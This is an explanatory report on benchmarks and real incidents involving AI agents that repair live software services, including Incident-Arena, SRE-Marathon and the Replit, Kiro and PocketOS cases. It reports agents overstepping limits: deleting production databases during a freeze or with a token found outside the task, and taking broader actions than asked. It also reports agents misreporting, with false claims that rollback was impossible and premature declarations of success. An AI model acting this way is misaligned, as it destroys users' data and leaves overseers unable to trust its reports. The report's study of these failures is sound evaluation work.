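Fu and colleagues say the checks in SREGym have no stated waiting period or restart, so a repair that failed an hour later could count as a success. They designed Incident-Arena to catch such repairs. It has 20 tasks on three applications: the open-source online shop Saleor, the business-management system ERPNext, and a workplace chat system, modelled on Slack, that they wrote themselves. Each task contains one to three faults, such as a database that won't save changes or a connection limit too low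 for the traffic.

The agent has an hour. It can read logs and measurements, but it can change only the parts of the system that the task gives it access to. After it declares the repair finished, or runs out of time, software stops it and grades the system for three minutes while simulated users carry on working. The grading has two parts, which the researchers call gates:

- The outcome gate requires the service's speed, error rate and volume of successful work to be within limits that the researchers measured on the healthy application.
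- The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact.

An attempt passes only if it clears both. If the agent restarted the shop's checkout, it would fail the safety gate because the connection leak would still be there. If it deleted a backlog of waiting orders to make the numbers look healthy, it would fail for destroying data. Before using a task, the researchers confirmed that a scripted repair passes it and that doing nothing fails.

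The study tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each at several levels of reasoning effort. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its attempts according to the paper's abstract, 65% according to its conclusion, and 60% according to a breakdown by task. Each configuration made only 60 attempts, so the difference between 60% and 65% is three attempts. Averaged over all effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came last with 26%.

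Of the 3,000 attempts, 2,129 (71%) cleared the outcome gate, but only 1,139 (38%) also cleared the safety gate. A test that checked only whether the service was working again would have reported nearly twice the success rate. SREGym uses different faults and a different definition of a repair, so its best repair rate of 78.5% doesn't mean that its older models were better than GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the safety failures are debatable. In 448 of the failed attempts, the agent changed a setting that the task didn't allow it to change, often in a different part of the system from the fault. The researchers kept their instructions brief and didn't show agents the checks, so some agents may have crossed limits that weren't in their instructions. A human engineer would be more likely to know the local rules, or could ask a colleague. A team that used an agent would have to write those rules down,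 and preferably enforce them through the agent's permissions.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had average scores five points apart, but their results on individual tasks differed far more. On a task where new records and background jobs both failed, Astra passed every attempt and Opus passed none. Opus passed 87% of its attempts at another task, in which messages slowed drastically and then storage slowed too, while Astra passed none. A team choosing between them would learn more from testing both on its own past incidents than from comparing their averages.

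### Why correct repairs still failed

The agents usually took the right actions but often failed anyway. In half of the attempts, they made their first correct change within about 3.3 minutes. Of the 2,967 attempts with a usable record of actions, 1,638 (55%) included every action in the researchers' reference repair. Of those, 966 (59%) passed and 672 failed.

In about half of these failures (340), the agent failed only on outcome, because it declared the incident over while the service was still outside its limits. Sometimes the remedy needed more time, because a queue was still draining or a service was still restarting. More often, the fault had left damage that also needed clearing up, such as duplicated records or a long backlog. In the checkout outage, this would be like rolling back the voucher release without looking for orders stuck halfway.

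Another 329 failed a safety check, most often because the agent went on to make harmful changes. In 145 attempts, it moved a maintenance job from one unsafe time to another. In 38, it set the limit on database connections correctly and then raised it above the permitted maximum. These counts are approximate because the paper's tables don't fully agree. One table covers all 3,000 attempts but shows only 246 that failed on outcome alone.

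Fu and colleagues conclude that the agents struggle most with knowing when to stop. The agents that waited longer did worse. Those that declared success within two minutes of completing the repair passed 71.7% of the time, compared with 18.6% for those that took ten minutes or more. Task difficulty doesn't explain this gap, because on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, the agents that finished within two minutes did better than those that waited at least five.

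Waiting probably didn't cause most of those failures. An agent that sees the service still having problems has good reason to stay, so the slow group contains more attempts that were already going wrong. Agents that stayed also had more time to damage their own repairs. Those that changed nothing after completing the repair passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that made another change. The researchers advise verifying the repair under realistic traffic and otherwise leaving it alone. A person could also enforce this by blocking further changes once the service recovers.

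Stopping too early was most obvious when a system had more than one fault. On the 12 such tasks, agents made 595 attempts that contained only part of the reference repair. They declared 549 of these attempts complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed. The agents had found and fixed a real fault, then apparently stopped looking for another.

A smaller experiment shows how a quick check can mislead an agent. The researchers modified one task so that a separate process put the fault back about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported that it had solved the problem in 11 of 17 attempts, each time after testing the database during the brief moment when it worked. On the normal version of the task, the same agent configuration repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 attempts. The researchers ran this experiment to test their grader, so it is weak evidence about agents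 in general.

Raising the models' reasoning effort barely helped. Across the eight models with the same five effort levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of an attempt rose from $1.46 to $3.38. With so few tasks, the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly 14 points. Muse Spark was an exception, improving from 23% to 42%. An agent can't find out whether a queue has drained by thinking longer before it acts, so this result fits the explanation that agents mostly fail at checking.

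The 20 tasks aren't a fair sample of real incidents, so the scores could be too low or too high. The researchers chose tasks that target gaps in the abilities of leading models, which lowers the scores compared with ordinary on-call work. But the agents started with a description of the problem and didn't have to pick a real incident out of a stream of alerts. Thirteen of the tasks use the chat system that the researchers built. Half of the paper's eight authors work for the companies Abundant AI and Adrenaline AI, so a replication by someone without a commercial interest would be useful.

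Some failures had little to do with skill. Model providers block requests that look like hacking, and the researchers counted a refusal as a failure after three unsuccessful retries. Muse Spark often ran out of time, which they blame on its provider. These failures still matter to an owner, because an on-call agent that refuses to work or waits too long for its provider leaves the checkout broken.

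### How agents compare with people

Incident-Arena has no human results. An experienced engineer who had never seen these applications might also fail many of the tasks if given an hour and the same narrow permissions. The best agent's 64.3% success rate therefore doesn't show whether a company would be better off with a human engineer.

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human database administrators on 106 scenarios, using running copies of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. A pass required restoring the database or removing the fault without breaking a safety rule. The human administrators passed 99 scenarios (93.4%), while the best AI system passed 19 (17.9%). The eight AI systems, including two agents running on GPT-5.5, together passed 12.4% of their attempts. They passed 19.6% on the easier scenarios and 7.6% on the harder ones.

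Safety again accounted for part of the gap. The automated systems restored the database or removed the fault in 19.6% of attempts, so more than a third of their successful repairs broke a safety rule. But they diagnosed the problem correctly in only 32.7% of attempts. This suggests that many failed much earlier than the agents in Incident-Arena, which usually found the right change within minutes. Incident-Arena tested newer models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, which may explain some of the difference. Database problems may also be harder, because the agent has to find the cause among thousands of measurements, and several remedies may work, each with different trade-offs. *DiagDBench* (2026), a larger test with 454 expert-annotated database problems, also found persistent limitations in several agents.

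The human score is the best reason to doubt that these tests are too hard. That score depends on how skilled and alert the administrators were, and whether they had the same time, tools and information as the agents. An agent that passes half as often as a specialist could still be useful if it starts work within seconds and hands over the incidents it can't solve. It would be much less useful if it declared those incidents solved, as the agents in Incident-Arena often did.

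## Keeping a service running when faults overlap

A single-incident test ends soon after the agent reports that it has finished, but a live checkout service keeps taking orders after a repair. Its next fault may begin before anyone has dealt with the first.

Suppose the payment company had also started failing at 14:12, during the shop's voucher outage. The engineer had ruled the payment company out because only the servers with the new version were rejecting orders. With a second fault, servers with the old version would have rejected orders too, and the same comparison would have led her to suspect the payment company instead of the vouchers. If she had rolled back anyway, many orders would still have failed, and she might have decided the rollback was a mistake and reversed it.

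One fault can also look like several. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment service whose new release keeps filling its memory. Payments slow down, the checkout retries them, and the extra traffic makes everything slower. An operator who saw only the checkout's alerts might add checkout servers, which could send even more retries to the slow payment service.

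An agent in charge of a service therefore has to work out which alerts belong to the same incident and which incident to handle first. It also has to remember what it has already tried, often across sessions.

### Sixty faults in an hour

SRE-Marathon, a benchmark released in September 2026, tests agents on overlapping faults in three demonstration applications: two online shops and a train-booking service. In each run, software injects about sixty faults in an hour, so several are usually active at once. The mix of faults follows one cloud provider's most serious incidents from 2020 and 2021. The software also reverses each fault after a while, whether or not the agent has repaired it.

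The designers built a catalogue of 700 faults, of which 427 involve bad code or a bad setting. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects anything that costs less than a dollar. Many of these faults arrive in an ordinary new release, through the same process the agent can use to deploy a fix. Others disrupt the application directly, for example by cutting off a service it depends on.

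The benchmark software calls the agent every 120 seconds and gives it 110 seconds to work. Each time, the agent receives every alert so far and any files it saved earlier. Some alerts are unrelated to the injected faults. The agent can read logs and source code, restart or roll back a service, change a setting, or write and deploy a patch.

For each fault, the agent can pass three stages:

- It correlates the fault if it puts at least one of the resulting alerts into an incident. Each incident counts for only one fault, so filing every alert together earns almost nothing.
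- It locates the fault if it names both the faulty service and the specific thing responsible, such as a setting.
- It repairs the fault if its action ends the symptoms and they stay away until the software reverses the fault.

A stage earns credit only if the agent has also passed the earlier ones. If there are N faults, and the agent correlates C of them, also locates L of those, and also repairs R of those, then:

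Marathon-Score = 100 × (C + L + R) / (3 × N)

Suppose an agent faces 60 faults, correlates 46, locates 29 of those 46 and repairs one of the 29. Its score is 100 × (46 + 29 + 1) / 180 = 42.2. A single attempt at a forbidden operation, such as reading stored passwords, would halve the score to 21.1, even if the system blocked the attempt.

An agent could score 42.2 while leaving 59 of the 60 faults unrepaired. It could score 33.3 by sorting the alerts perfectly and doing nothing else. The score therefore measures progress through the work and is a poor guide to how many customers could still buy something.

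### What the agents managed to do

The designers compared ten methods. Nine used an AI model, and the designers ran each with Kimi K2.5 and again with GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth, Runbook, used no model. It looked up each alert in a fixed table and took the listed action, such as a rollback when too many requests failed.

The table shows some of the results, averaged over the three applications. The repair column includes repairs that earned no credit because the agent had missed an earlier stage. In the last column, 100% means users fared as badly as when nobody acted, and a higher figure means they fared worse.

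| Method and model | Marathon-Score | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Harm to users, compared with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92% |
| Runbook, no model | 33.5 | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111% |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.3 | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 85% |
| ORBIT, Kimi K2.5 | 25.6 | 76.8% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 25.4 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 87% |
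| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0% | 151% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4 | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 86% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.3 | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 81% |

Runbook, which follows fixed rules, beat 17 of the 18 combinations of agent and model. The exception, Keep-agent with Kimi, also used fixed rules to group most of its alerts before the model diagnosed the problem and planned the repair. RAG gave the same models the same kind of information but left the grouping to them. It scored 23.5 with Kimi and 8.2 with Luna, while Keep-agent scored 41.3 and 31.3. A team with many alerts could probably gain a lot by grouping them with simple rules before passing them to a model.

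Few methods repaired any faults, and the highest repair rate was Runbook's 2.4%. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, once with Kimi and twice with Luna, out of more than 3,000 faults injected across all the runs.

The agents often acted on the right service but chose a remedy that didn't work. ReAct, which starts a new conversation each time the software calls it, took 46 actions with Kimi, and 44 of them were aimed at faults it never repaired. As alerts piled up, it mostly wrote more reports, from about four per call to more than 35.

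Some agents found the right remedy too late. In one run, a bad release broke a shop's checkout while four other faults were active. Keep-agent rolled the release back three minutes later, and the checkout recovered before the software reversed the fault at the ten-minute mark. In another run, Claude Code identified the service affected by the same type of fault, but then made two useless settings changes and tried a patch that the system's safeguards rejected. By the time it tried a rollback, the software was about to reverse the fault, so the repair didn't count.

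Outside the benchmark, the bad release would have stayed in place and Claude Code's rollback would probably have worked. The engineer at the invented shop took 20 minutes to start her rollback, so the benchmark would have given her no credit for repairing a fault that lasted ten minutes. The repair rates therefore measure speed as well as skill, and probably understate how many faults the agents could eventually have fixed.

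### Whether the agents made things worse

In seven of the 19 combinations, including Runbook, users fared worse than when nobody acted. RAG with Kimi did worst, with about 50% more harm to users than with no action. It took 68 actions, nearly half of them on services with no active fault, so it may well have broken things that were working.

Smaller differences are weaker evidence. ORBIT never changed anything in the system, yet its harm figures were 93% with Kimi and 99% with Luna. The 93% must be due to random variation, so Keep-agent's 92% is no evidence that it helped anyone. Another agent, OpsMem, made only five changes in three runs with Kimi and had a harm figure of 124%. Either those five changes were very damaging or the measure is even noisier than it appeared with ORBIT. It's hard to tell which, because each comparison had only one recording without any action.

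No agent attempted a forbidden operation, but some acted outside the part of the system that the incident had affected. With Luna, this was true of about a third of ReAct's actions.

### Whether a better agent would cope

The designers chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna because they were cheap, and limited spending to less than $8 a run. Neither was among the strongest models available. At $50 an order, the fictional checkout takes in $5,000 a minute, so its owner would pay for a better model during an outage.

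Some evidence suggests that a stronger model would do better. In tests by Fu and colleagues, which included stronger models, half of the attempts reached a correct change within about 3.3 minutes, soon enough for a fault that lasts ten minutes. But with only 110 seconds per call, the agent would have to stop partway through its investigation and resume it at the next call, with new alerts waiting.

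The faults also came extremely fast. At Google's estimate of six hours of work per incident, sixty incidents would take 360 hours, though that includes the write-ups and bug fixes. A human team would surely miss most of the faults too, and the main results include no human comparison.

The designers also ran shorter tests with ReAct and Kimi, in which every fault stayed active until the end. ReAct repaired 15 of 30 faults when each run had five, but only 11 of 60 when each run had ten. In the full runs, it repaired 0.6%. The full runs also differed in their schedules, machines and fault durations, so the number of faults may not explain the whole drop. Even with five faults per run, ReAct did all three tasks (correlating, locating and repairing) for only one fault in six.

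The scores also depend on which faults the schedule includes. On one of the shops, ReAct with Kimi scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on three schedules. The main comparison is fairer because all ten methods faced the same schedule, but another schedule could change the order of methods with similar scores.

Evidence from real services would help more than another benchmark, but little exists. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models for this work, found in a search that ended in August 2026. Fourteen only advised people, and six could investigate but not change anything. The other two could make changes within narrow limits, but no controlled comparison showed whether either improved recovery in production.

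### Remembering earlier incidents

An engineer who has seen a connection leak before will recognise the next one sooner. The agents in SRE-Marathon kept some memory between calls, but they differed in so many other ways that their scores don't show how much the memory helped. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of memory better in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*. They gave Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stream of 200 incidents adapted from the tests by Clark and colleagues, each with one or more faults, and repeated the stream with different kinds of memory.

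With no memory of earlier incidents, the agent correctly diagnosed and repaired 62.7% of the incidents it was given. Its success rate fell to 31.8% with an obvious form of memory, in which every past record was kept and the agent could choose from summaries and search the full records. It spent a long time reading, and once an old incident looked relevant, it tended to pursue the same explanation even when later evidence supported a different one.

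After each incident, Li and colleagues' own system writes a short playbook on how to recognise and repair the fault. It also writes a detector, a small program that watches for signs of the fault and suggests the playbook. With these, the agent succeeded in 65.4% of incidents, only about five more in 200 than with no memory. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Memory mainly made the system faster. In a separate test on new versions of faults it had already seen, the median time to finish an incident fell from 584 seconds to 282 with memory. The success rate was 60% with memory and 63.3% without it. Playbooks also did little harm when they didn't apply. In 9 of 30 incidents with unfamiliar faults, a detector suggested an irrelevant playbook, and the agent checked it and moved on without taking longer overall.

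The researchers reinstalled the applications for every incident, so a bad repair in one couldn't affect the next. On a live service, repairs stay in place, so a playbook that raises the limit on database connections might fix the checkout three times and overload the database the fourth time. The experiment can't show whether an agent would notice that its own earlier repairs had caused the problem.

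### Noticing that something is wrong

An agent with a good memory still has to know when to start work. SRE-Marathon supplies the alerts, and the agent can't add new alert rules. During a trial run, the designers found a fault too small to trigger any alert. The owner of a real service would have to notice such gaps and improve the monitoring.

Monitoring a service continuously with a model would be expensive, so Li and colleagues use ordinary programs to monitor it and call the model only when one of them finds a problem. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether agents write such checks well. In one task, an agent wrote a program that added and removed copies of a simulated service as demand changed, along with checks on the program's assumptions. The program then ran without the agent under changed conditions, and the researchers counted a failure when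 it lost more than half of its original performance.

The checks written by Codex, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, missed 64% of the failures. Yet Codex repaired every unreported failure in this task once the researchers called it back, even without being told what had changed. The test covered only 25 failures of four programs, so the true miss rate could be much lower or higher. But the checks also missed at least half of the failures in three of the other four tasks.

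A simple rule did far better. It raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half its usual level. It missed only 8% of the failures in the service task, and it never raised an alarm for a program that was still working well. This supports the advice from Google's engineers to alert on what users experience. A more sensitive monitor, which learned the normal range of many measurements, caught every failure. But it also raised an alarm in 52% of the cases where conditions had changed and the program was still working, so an on-call engineer would soon learn to ignore it.

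Part of the problem was the instructions, which in most tasks didn't tell the agents that an alarm would call them back. When the researchers told Codex that only a broken check would call it back, the share of failures it missed fell from 69% to 6% in a video game and from 95% to 0% in a task compiling daily reports. Three other models still missed at least 84% of failures after the same explanation. A team that asks an agent to write its monitoring should therefore explain what the alarms are for, then break something on purpose to see whether one goes off.

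Counting successes also works only if the software can identify them correctly. If the checkout rejected every item under a dollar, most orders would still go through and the simple rule would not trigger an alert. If it accepted every order but charged the wrong price, every order would count as a success and the error would go unnoticed until customers complained.

Letting an agent judge its own work has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues had an agent install 11 applications from their source code and decide when each was working. It declared success every time, but only four of the applications passed an independent test with simulated users. When a second agent wrote the health checks and decided whether each application had passed, all 11 succeeded, although the average installation took 107 minutes instead of 46.

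## When agents damage live systems

Agents in tests like these work on copies of services, so researchers can undo any damage by starting again. Some companies have let agents work on or near systems with real users, where mistakes are harder to undo. There are detailed public accounts of three cases, but most come from people or companies with an interest in who gets the blame.

### Replit and the ignored freeze

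Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025, he was building an app for it on Replit, where users describe what they want and an agent writes and runs the code. According to SaaStr, he had spent more than 100 hours on the app over nine days when the agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had full access to the database. SaaStr says Replit had no means of enforcing a freeze. Lemkin also hadn't realised that Replit used the same database for testing and for live data. As a result, a command that would have been harmless in a separate test database destroyed live records.

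The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and a rollback recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's claim. If he had believed it and given up, the loss would have been permanent.

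Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began giving each app separate databases for testing and live data, improved its rollbacks, and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. The Stack criticized Lemkin for calling a quickly built pet project "production". It also noted that he hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell what he had asked the agent to do just before the deletion.

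### Kiro and the AWS interruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing business, and Kiro is its coding agent. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro change a live system in December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who didn't say what Kiro was meant to fix. There is no public account of how AWS restored the service.

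Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. A second person normally had to approve such a change, but the engineers hadn't required that here.

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was limited to one of 39 regions and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending. It also said no customer had contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. In the statement, Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted, and it didn't deny that Kiro made the change.

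Both accounts describe too much access, but they disagree about whether to call that an AI failure. Amazon had told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon is right that tighter permissions could have prevented the interruption. But deleting the environment was also a decision, and a person with the same permissions might have chosen a smaller repair. Engineers do sometimes rebuild an environment on purpose, so it's hard to say how bad that decision was without knowing the original fault.

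The Financial Times also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon coding assistant. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in the company.

### PocketOS and the deleted volume

PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles, lost data on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted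 PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The volume contained the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The agent deleted the volume with an access token (which works like a password for software) that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could also delete data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. He says Railway offered narrower tokens but didn't make it obvious which one to pick, whereas Crane says customers couldn't restrict tokens at all. They may both be partly right, because most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes only limit which projects a token can reach, and Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do within a project.

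Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted the volume immediately. The backups seemed to have gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

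Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. According to him, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. The agent therefore didn't destroy the data and backups for good, though Crane first feared it had. But for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and during that time the backups were little help to a rental firm with customers waiting.

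Crane blames Cursor for rules that didn't stop the agent, and Railway for an interface that deleted data without confirmation. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface, and Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as an admission of some fault. Crane says less about the part played by his own company, PocketOS, which had left a powerful token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup outside Railway.

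### Why the confession explains little

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession. Replit's agent gave a similar account, writing that it had "panicked".

These texts aren't evidence of why the agents acted. A model writes such an answer afterward, from a conversation that by then includes the command, the rules and an angry user asking for an explanation. It is likely to produce an apology with a believable motive, whatever led to the command.

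Some parts of the confession can be checked against other evidence. Railway confirms the deletion request, and Crane says the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's instructions and those of his own project. The supposed guess about staging is plausible, given where the agent was working. The agent's log from before the deletion would show more, but Crane's post doesn't include it.

### Which mistakes a careful person could also make

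Coverage of these cases often uses the word "rogue" for several failures that need different remedies. An agent can act on a wrong assumption about the system or act outside its task, and the infrastructure can let one action destroy both the data and the backups.

Careful people often have wrong beliefs about a system. Lemkin didn't know that his test data and live data shared a database, and Crane didn't know what his token could do. In 2017, before companies used agents like these, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted its production database by mistake. A careful engineer usually checks before doing something irreversible, but checking helps only if she knows what to look for. An engineer who ran a destructive test on what she took to be Lemkin's test database would have deleted the same records as the agent.

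Bad infrastructure is also dangerous when people operate it. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had deleted a production volume through the same interface. They were trying to fix a database with two volumes attached and deleted the wrong one. The post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. So at least one person at Railway knew about this difference before Crane's agent made the PocketOS deletion.

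PocketOS is the only one of the three cases in which a single action seemed to remove both the data and the backups. Replit's backups survived, and neither side in the Kiro dispute mentions lost data.

The agents seem least like careful engineers when they act outside the task. People also exceed their instructions, but a careful engineer who had been warned eleven times not to change anything would be very unlikely to run a destructive command. Nor would one doing a routine job in staging be likely to search unrelated files for a token and use it to delete storage. Kiro's case is harder to classify. If the engineers had told it to repair the environment however it saw fit, deleting the environment may have been a poor choice but still within the task.

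Abdelwahab says that people, unlike agents, know the difference between staging and production, and stop and ask for help after a mistake. A customer's report of a lost volume in his company's forum shows that knowing the difference isn't always enough, although the customer did then ask for help.

A clearer description of the system might correct an agent's wrong belief, but it wouldn't stop an agent from ignoring an instruction. A delay on deletions protects the data from both agents and people, even if nobody knows why the deletion happened. At PocketOS, nobody could have stepped in within nine seconds, so only safeguards set up beforehand could have helped.

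### Why these cases give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the number of tasks attempted. Suppose the public learned of ten databases deleted by agents in a year. If agents had carried out 100,000 tasks on live databases that year, the known failure rate would be one in 10,000. With 100 million tasks, it would be one in 10 million. Nobody has published the real number of tasks, because routine successes don't make the news.

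The count of failures is also incomplete, because a company that loses data quietly has little reason to tell anyone. Lemkin was already posting about his experiment, and Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so their failures became known quickly. The Kiro interruption became widely known only two months later, after employees talked to a newspaper. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume got one reply on the forum, and the forum's software later marked the thread as solved because it was inactive.

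Some reports of damage are wrong. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026), a Railway user posting as danniel-porto said that an agent had erased his data. Railway's support bot replied that his screenshots showed the changes had been discarded and so had never taken effect. Public registers can repeat such errors. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes the data loss as permanent even though Lemkin got his records back.

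Companies can also influence whether an incident counts as an AI failure. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that before a meeting, someone deleted the reference to AI's role from Amazon's internal document on its 2026 retail outages.

Even a complete count of incidents caused by AI agents would need to be compared with incidents in work done without AI. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statement gives no figures for work done with or without them. Ordinary software can do far more damage than Kiro did. An AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT offline. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

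The cases are still useful because a single case shows that a failure can happen. The owner of the hypothetical checkout can find out whether one password could delete both her orders and her backups, even if she doesn't know how often agents delete databases.

### How often agents overstep in a controlled test

Researchers who set the tasks themselves can count both failures and attempts. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to harmless but vague instructions in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They wrote 69 tasks in software development and operations, such as rolling back a release, silencing an alert or deleting old files. They based each one on a real incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

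Each task came in 32 versions. The system and the correct action stayed the same, but the instruction varied in three ways:

- how clearly it stated what to do, on four levels;
- how precisely it identified what to act on, on four levels, from a full name to a phrase such as "the old one" when several things matched;
- whether it placed the work on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

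This gave 4 × 4 × 2 × 69 = 2,208 instructions. The researchers tested five combinations of agent software and model: Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini in Codex and OpenCode, and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode. They turned off all approval requests, so each agent could run any command immediately.

A program then compared the system before and after. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or took an action that was broader or more destructive than the task required, such as deleting the right file with a command that also deleted nearby files. A safe success meant doing what the user intended and nothing more.

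The agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they took action, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract gives this range without the caveat that it excludes runs in which the agent did nothing. Across all runs, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

Agents did worst when the instruction was vague about the target. When it named the target in full, 67.9% of their actions were safe successes. With the vaguest description, only 8.6% were, and the agents changed the wrong thing 75.1% of the time. When the instruction was vague about what to do, safe successes fell less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. The agents acted almost as often when the possible damage was greater, in 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems compared with 65.5% on contained ones.

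When a user tells an agent to "delete the old one", the best response is often to ask which one. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. DeepSeek had the highest rate of safe success (36.8% of all runs) but also the highest rate of overstepping (46.3%), so a test that counted only completed tasks would have made it look like the best choice. The surrounding software also affected how often a model asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of its runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, and Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier.

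Agents went beyond the necessary scope most often on the tasks most like on-call work. They did so in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring and 59.8% on deployment and traffic, compared with 14.4% on managing work items such as bug reports. A change to a traffic rule or an alert can affect many services, so a small misunderstanding can have wider effects. The 77.2% figure is rough, because the paper lists seven infrastructure and monitoring tasks in one place and mentions only three in another.

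These percentages don't predict how often an agent would overstep at work. The researchers deliberately made most of the instructions vague, and when several things match "the old one", a guess will usually be wrong. A company whose engineers name the exact target should see fewer mistakes. The grader also accepted only one correct action per task, so it may have counted some defensible alternatives as overstepping. No people took the test, and a new employee given the same instructions might also guess.

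Requiring approval would probably stop some of these actions, but it's unclear how many. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may deserve approval, but people who nearly always say yes may stop reading them closely.

Two of the three models were small and inexpensive, and stronger models may overstep less. But the PocketOS agent acted outside its task even though it ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane calls Anthropic's flagship.

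## How much evidence a reliability claim needs

Suppose a vendor offers the shop an agent that fixed 90% of the faults in a test. Two very different agents could have that average. A predictable agent might always fix nine kinds of fault and never fix a tenth, such as DNS faults. An erratic agent might fix every kind nine times out of ten, with no way to tell in advance when it will fail. The shop could send DNS faults straight to an engineer if it used the predictable agent, but it would need an engineer ready for every incident if it used the erratic one.

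### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers can tell such agents apart by setting each task several times. They use two measures:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds;
- pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and one result doesn't affect the odds of the next, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. The erratic agent, with p = 0.9, has a 99.999% chance of at least one success in five attempts, but only a 59% chance (0.9^5) of five in a row.

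A developer who uses an agent to write code can throw away failed attempts and keep one that works, so a high pass@k may be good enough. When an agent runs a live checkout, customers can't buy anything while it is failing, so the checkout's owner should care more about pass^k.

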